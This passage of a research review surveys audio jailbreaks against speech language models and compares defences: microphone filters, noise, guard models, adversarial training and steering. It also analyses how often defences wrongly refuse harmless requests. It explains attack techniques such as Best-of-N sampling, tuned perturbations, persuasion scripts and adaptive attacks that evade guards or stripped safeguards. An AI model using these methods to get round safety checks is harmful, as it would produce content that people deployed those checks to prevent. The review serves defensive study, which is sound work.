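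Some of the attacked models gave the answer and then added a refusal. It looks as if they detected the harm in the request too late, but the harmful text they had just written could have triggered the refusal instead.

The evidence on plain spoken requests conflicts. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless questions lay closer together in Qwen2-Audio's internal activity when spoken than when typed, which suggests that the model recognizes harm less well in speech. But they looked at the last layer, where the activity reflects the coming answer. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that spoken harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated at every layer of the same model. Both teams relied on visual maps, which can distort distances.

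Lin and colleagues also tried to make Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio refuse more by steering them with directions computed from speech, but the models gave more harmful answers. One direction pointed from the models' activity on harmful requests to their activity on harmless ones. Its failure is unsurprising, because Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction points the opposite way. The failure of the other direction, which pointed from harmful requests the models answered to ones they refused, is harder to explain. Foo and Lee did raise Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal score with a direction computed from speech, but they measured only the first token of the answer.

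Steering is an imprecise test. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that steering open speech models towards fewer mistaken refusals could also make them refuse less often when they should. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal in text models, and deleting one direction left parts of the mechanism intact. An experiment on a single direction can therefore miss much of what produces a refusal.

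A speech model might also understand a harmful request and have a working refusal mechanism, yet answer because the request never activates that mechanism. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in four image-reading models. The models kept the refusal mechanism they had learned from text, but most unsafe requests containing images fell outside the region of activity that triggers it. Between 83% and 98% of the models' answers to such requests addressed the harmful intent at least in part, so the models hadn't misunderstood. Pushing the activity into that region produced refusals, even of harmless requests. If unusual speech, such as a panicked voice, has the same effect as images, developers would need to train the model to represent that speech more like the typed requests it already refuses.

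## Can defences stop audio attacks without refusing ordinary speech?

Developers can defend a speech model at the microphone, in the recording, in the transcript, through training, or inside the model while it runs. The right place depends on why the attacks work:

| If attacks work because… | …the matching defence is |
|---|---|
| the device obeys any sound it picks up | a filter over the microphone, or a check on who is speaking |
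| an attacker can tune the waveform | added noise, noise removal, or training on tuned attacks |
| safety training ignores how speech sounds | safety training on varied speech |
| the words persuade the model | a guard model that checks the transcript or the audio |
| the model notices the harm but doesn't refuse | steering or repairing its internal activity |

Any of these defences can also make a product worse for people with harmless requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls this the "alignment tax" and treats it as a critical challenge for audio defences.

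### Two defences on ten open models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues measured both the protection and the cost in their comparison of ten open models. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and tested two defences. VoiceShield is a guard model, a separate program that checks each recording and can block it before the speech model answers. The other defence was a defensive prompt, a standing written instruction that tells the model to be careful about harmful requests. The table gives success rates, with benign refusals in the last row:

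| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing (role-play or fiction) | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Acoustic Best-of-N, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal Best-of-N, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
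| Average of the rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The average includes plain requests, which aren't really attacks. Without them, the three averages would be 28%, 19% and 8%.

VoiceShield stopped almost every literal jailbreak prompt but was less effective against the same requests asked plainly. It may be detecting typical jailbreak wording more than harmful requests. It had little effect on requests buried in harmless material.

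The two Best-of-N attacks had 20 tries per request, while the others had one. A 3% chance of success on each of 20 independent tries would be enough to produce the acoustic figure. The acoustic version used one neutral English recording of each request and 19 with a random language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. It was largely a test of translated requests, since 86% of its 2,000 recordings weren't in English. Translation may partly explain why VoiceShield did so badly against it, but it's probably not the only reason, because VoiceShield also didn't help much against the signal version, which kept the English words and changed properties such as tempo, pitch and echo.

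The defensive prompt worked against every attack, including those that depend on sound. Roh and colleagues had found that a written instruction almost eliminated harmful answers from their weakened models, but they didn't check how it affected harmless requests. Here, such an instruction made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. With no attack and no defence, 23 of the 200 requests got an answer from all ten models, compared with two when the defensive prompt was used.

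These refusal rates are probably higher than users would see, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests cover the same topics as its harmful ones. But the requests were all spoken in one neutral, middle-aged male voice, so the comparison can't show whether the defences refuse upset, elderly or strongly accented speakers more often.

### A million harmless requests

Suppose a voice service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones (an invented ratio), with the harmful ones spread evenly over the six rows of attacks above. If every request behaved like those in the comparison, the results would be:

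| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 171,000 | 307,000 | 461,000 |
| Harmful answers given | 245 | 165 | 64 |

VoiceShield would refuse 136,000 more harmless requests to prevent 80 harmful answers, or 1,700 refusals per harmful answer prevented. The defensive prompt would refuse 290,000 more to prevent 181, or about 1,600 per harmful answer. Although the prompt refuses far more harmless requests in total, it is no less efficient by this measure.

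Most everyday requests are about things like the weather, and a model has no reason to refuse them. If only one harmless request in 50 resembled those in JailbreakBench and the service answered all the others, VoiceShield would add 2,720 refusals, or 34 for each harmful answer prevented, and the prompt would add 5,800, or 32 for each. The number of harmless requests refused in practice therefore depends heavily on how often ordinary users say things that sound dangerous, which a benchmark of borderline requests can't measure.

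### Filters over the microphone

Ultrasonic commands turn into audible ones inside the microphone, so a filter has to stop them before they reach it. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) built such a filter from 3D-printed resin. It fits over the microphone of a phone or smart speaker and needs no power or software.

The filter contains small chambers that absorb sound at the pitch where they resonate. One chamber normally absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 chambers. Ning and colleagues placed the chambers 0.1 millimetres apart, close enough to affect one another. This widened each chamber's band almost fourfold, so three were enough. In simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through.

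A coiled channel distorts tuned perturbations by strongly amplifying sound near its resonant frequency, while leaving most of the speech recognisable. A channel of length *L* resonates at about *c*/(4*L*), where *c* is the speed of sound, so a 28.5-millimetre path resonates at 343/(4 × 0.0285), or roughly 3,000 hertz. The resin is also opaque, so it blocks lasers.

In laboratory tests on nine devices, the filter stopped three ultrasonic attacks and five tuned ones at the distances where they normally work. With the loudspeaker only 10 centimetres away, it still stopped over 97% of the tuned attacks. The devices recognised every ordinary command from a synthetic voice and 20 volunteers. But these were short commands like "Play music" in a quiet room, and a speech model might have more trouble with a long request or a subtle tone of voice.

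Other defences check whether a command comes from a live person. VocalPrint uses radar to detect vibrations in the speaker's throat, and EarArray compares when a sound reaches each of several microphones. Ning and colleagues point out that such methods tend to need extra equipment or access to audio that smart-speaker makers don't provide.

These defences shouldn't make a model refuse more requests, since they don't screen requests by content. They help against strangers who hide commands in sound, but not against users who jailbreak their own assistants, because those users are live people speaking normally. A filter would also let through audible instructions in a foreign language, which often worked in the tests on tool-using agents.

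### Adding noise and removing it

A little random noise can disrupt a tuned perturbation, which depends on precise values, and still leave speech intelligible. Peri and colleagues therefore added noise to every recording before their models processed it. Noise with a millionth of the speech's energy, about as much as the perturbations had, cut the attack's success rate from 90–94% to 3–8%. Slightly louder noise cut it to under 5% on all four models. They found no significant loss of helpfulness.

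Much louder noise causes many more transcription errors. Djanibekov and colleagues tested three such levels on Qwen2-Audio. The share of words transcribed wrongly rose from 2.6% to between 7% and 28% on clear recordings, and from 5% to as much as 58% on more difficult ones. A model defended this way might seldom refuse anyone, but it would misinterpret many speakers, especially those whose speech is already hard to recognise.

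An ordinary denoising program worked better, raising the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%. The word error rate on clear recordings was 3.4%, and the quality of the model's answers to harmless audio fell from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, propose running the model on an input and nine noisy copies of it, sorting the ten answers into two groups by meaning, and choosing one from the larger group. They designed the defence for images and audio but tested it only on images, where it cut the attack success rate on one model from 41% to 24%. It also takes ten times the computation.

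Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, use the attackers' own technique for defence. They start from recordings of attacks and use projected gradient descent to find one fixed perturbation that makes a refusal more likely. The product then adds it to every input. To avoid spoiling ordinary speech, they change only 48 of the 128 frequency bands in the spectrogram. They choose the bands with the highest values of:

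*s = g_safe / (g_speech + ε)*

Here *g_safe* measures how strongly a band affects refusal, *g_speech* measures how strongly it affects transcription, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On a standard transcription test, Qwen2-Audio got 27% of words wrong without this selection and 8.7% with it, compared with 6.9% for the undefended model. The defended model's answers to harmless audio scored 5.69 out of 10, down from 6.25.

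These are average success rates over four open models:

| Attack | No defence | Added noise | Examples of refusals in the prompt | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, tuned sound after the request | 53.5% | 15.0% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave, perturbation over the request | 68.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% |
| Gupta and colleagues' tuned sounds | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| PAIR, reworded after each failure | 39.1% | 35.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |
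| Harmful examples placed before the request | 18.3% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Persuasion | 41.2% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% |
| Average | 41.6% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 14.6% |

The 4.6% average in the paper's abstract is for one version of AdvWave, while the average over all six attacks is 14.6%. Both defences that change the sound worked well against tuned sounds but poorly against persuasion, which suggests that these are separate weaknesses. A product that only cleans up its audio would remain vulnerable to a persuasive script.

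### Guards that check words and sounds

A guard model can stop a script if it recognises the request in it. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses two detectors. One detects sounds that a transcript would miss, such as gunfire, a child's voice or a public figure's voice. The other transcribes the speech and sorts the text into categories such as fraud or misinformation. Written rules combine the detectors' scores. For instance, a rule might block a politician's cloned voice only if the words are also misinformation. Developers can change a rule without retraining either detector.

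AudioGuard classified 87% of test recordings correctly on average, compared with 74% for Gemini 3 acting as a judge. The largest gains came on a benchmark built by AudioGuard's own developers. On four benchmarks made by others, AudioGuard averaged about 88% and Gemini 3 about 84%. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, less than half as long as Gemini 3, but a pause of that length is still noticeable in live conversation. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds.

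Accuracy doesn't show how many harmless requests a guard would block. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless recordings, 90% accuracy could mean that the guard misjudges 10% of each, or that it catches every harmful recording but blocks 20% of the harmless ones. Kang and colleagues included difficult harmless recordings, such as news reports and safety training, but their main results don't show how often the guard blocked them.

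A simpler option is to transcribe the speech and give the model only the text, turning an end-to-end model into a cascade. In *AEGIS*'s tests on Qwen2-Audio, this cut unsafe answers to spoken dialogues from 42% to 3% and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 1.4 percentage points. But unsafe answers rose from 17% to 31% on a test set that included spelled-out words and other languages. The model also loses access to the speaker's tone, and that access is much of the reason for using an end-to-end model.

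### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. For each harmful recording *x*, the trainer looks for the worst small perturbation *δ*, then adjusts the model's weights *θ* to make a refusal more likely despite it:

*min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]*

*L* is low when the model is likely to refuse, so the attacker's step raises it and the trainer's step lowers it. With ten attack steps per recording, each update takes roughly eleven passes through the model instead of one. In 2024, Peri and colleagues considered this training impractical for large language models. A year later, *Defending Speech-enabled LLMs Against Adversarial Jailbreak Threats*, by Antonios Alexos and several of the same researchers, applied it to a small speech model. According to Feng and colleagues, this made the model safer than standard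 safety training did. The method should help most against perturbations like those used in training, but there is little reason to expect it to protect against a persuasive story.

Training can also target the model's internal representations. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) report that their defence of this kind raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.88% on average. They designed it for plain harmful questions, however, and warn that audio jailbreaks may still work. When the *AEGIS* team retrained the defence on their own data, refusals of harmless requests rose by 11 points, while unsafe answers became only slightly rarer on two sets of jailbreaks and more common on a third.

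If delivery is the problem, the natural remedy is to include panicked, whispered and hurried speech in safety training, along with harmless requests in the same voices so that the model doesn't learn to distrust those voices. The evidence that this would work is indirect. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on many voices and then found no difference in safety between speakers, but it didn't test strong emotion. AudioGuard's text classifier, which reads transcripts, learned from English examples alone and still improved in all 17 languages tested. This suggests that a guard may not need examples of every variation, but it is only weak evidence about learning to handle tone of voice.

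### Repairing the model's activity

Defences that act inside a running model try to restore a refusal that an attack has suppressed. *SPIRIT*, by Djanibekov and colleagues, does this by copying activity from a clean recording into the units that the attack changed most. The researchers also tried adding a constant to those units or setting them to zero. Adding a constant in the audio encoder left 86% of words wrong on clear recordings.

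Copying clean values into the model stopped up to 99% of the attacks, but *SPIRIT* took those values from the original recording from before the attack, which a real product wouldn't have. A product would have to estimate them from a denoised copy, and denoising alone had already stopped 99.2%. The method's advantage would be better service for harmless users. With a denoiser and 5% of the language model's units replaced, answers to harmless audio scored 6.80, about the same as with no defence. This takes three times the usual computation. The check for safe answers looked for matching phrases, so it could also count a meaningless reply as safe.

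*SARSteer*, by Lin and colleagues, adds a refusal direction to the model's activations. Simpler steering had failed in their tests, and defensive prompts had made the model refuse too much harmless speech, so they designed it to avoid both problems.

*AEGIS* intervenes only when it detects danger. A small network reads a middle layer and produces a risk score *g* between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, adapters (small sets of extra weights) change the activity *h* in later layers:

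*h ← h + α·g·B(A(h))*

*A* and *B* are the trained weights, and *α* sets the strength. The strength increases until the model shows signs of refusing. The original model stays unchanged. Across six models and three sets of attacks, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when the researchers left the tested benchmark out of training.

They also compared several defences on Qwen2-Audio, retraining those that needed it on the same data as their own. The first three columns of figures give the rate of unsafe answers, and the last gives the change in refusals of harmless requests:

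| Defence | Read-aloud jailbreaks | Spelled words, varied speech | Dialogues | Harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| Transcript only | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 points |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| *Reshaping Representation Space* | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| *SARSteer* | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
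| *AEGIS* | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8% of the harmless requests without a defence and 78% with *SARSteer*. These requests come from XSTest, a set written to sound dangerous, so the rates do not describe ordinary conversation. They still show that a defence designed to limit refusals of harmless requests can fail to do so on another team's test.

The comparison also favours *AEGIS* because its own designers ran it, on a model where it works unusually well. Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers to 10% and 13% of the first two kinds of attack, respectively, when *AEGIS* hadn't been trained on them. The paper calls the extra refusals marginal, at 6.3 points on average, but Gemma 4 E4B's refusal rate nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%. The risk score helps limit the extra refusals. When the researchers removed it and left the adapters on for every request, Qwen2-Audio's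 refusal rate rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results come from attacks prepared without the defence in place. An attacker who knows about a defence *D* can tune the perturbation *δ* to maximise *L*(*θ*, *D*(*x* + *δ*)), which makes a refusal as unlikely as possible after the defence has changed the sound. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages over many noise samples, just as attackers average over simulated rooms so that an attack still works when played through a loudspeaker.

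Jin and colleagues tested six defences on LLaMA-Omni against an attacker who knew about them. ALMGuard had cut the AdvWave attack's success rate on that model from 78% to 3%. When the attacker knew about ALMGuard, the reduction was only 11.9%, and the attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. It succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of the other five defences. Smoothing the audio even made the attack stronger, perhaps because tuning the perturbation through the smoothing made it more robust.

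Peri and colleagues also found that an informed attacker could get past their added noise, though less often and only with a more audible perturbation. The louder sound would be a serious drawback for someone attacking a stranger's phone, but not for users jailbreaking their own assistants.

Djanibekov and colleagues argue that *SPIRIT* holds up against an attacker with full access to the model, but they computed their attacks on the undefended version. The *AEGIS* paper acknowledges that it didn't test attackers who know about the defence. Such attackers might tune a sound to keep the risk score below the threshold so that the adapters never switch on. The tests of MetaGuardian used reproductions of published attacks. Its designers have released the printing files, so an attacker could print a copy and tune sounds by playing them through it. Adversarial training, by contrast, includes an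 attacker with full access from the start, but that attacker can use only the perturbations the trainer allows.

Attackers can get around some defences by repeated sampling, without knowing how the defences work. In the ten-model comparison, an attempt succeeded only if it passed both VoiceShield and the model's own refusals, but the attacker could keep trying until one did. Acoustic Best-of-N still reached 44% success within 20 tries this way. Keeping the guard's design secret would not have prevented this, but a limit on tries would have made it harder. Users can remove a guard, a prompt or an adapter from a downloaded model, which leaves only what the model learned in training, and further training can weaken that too.
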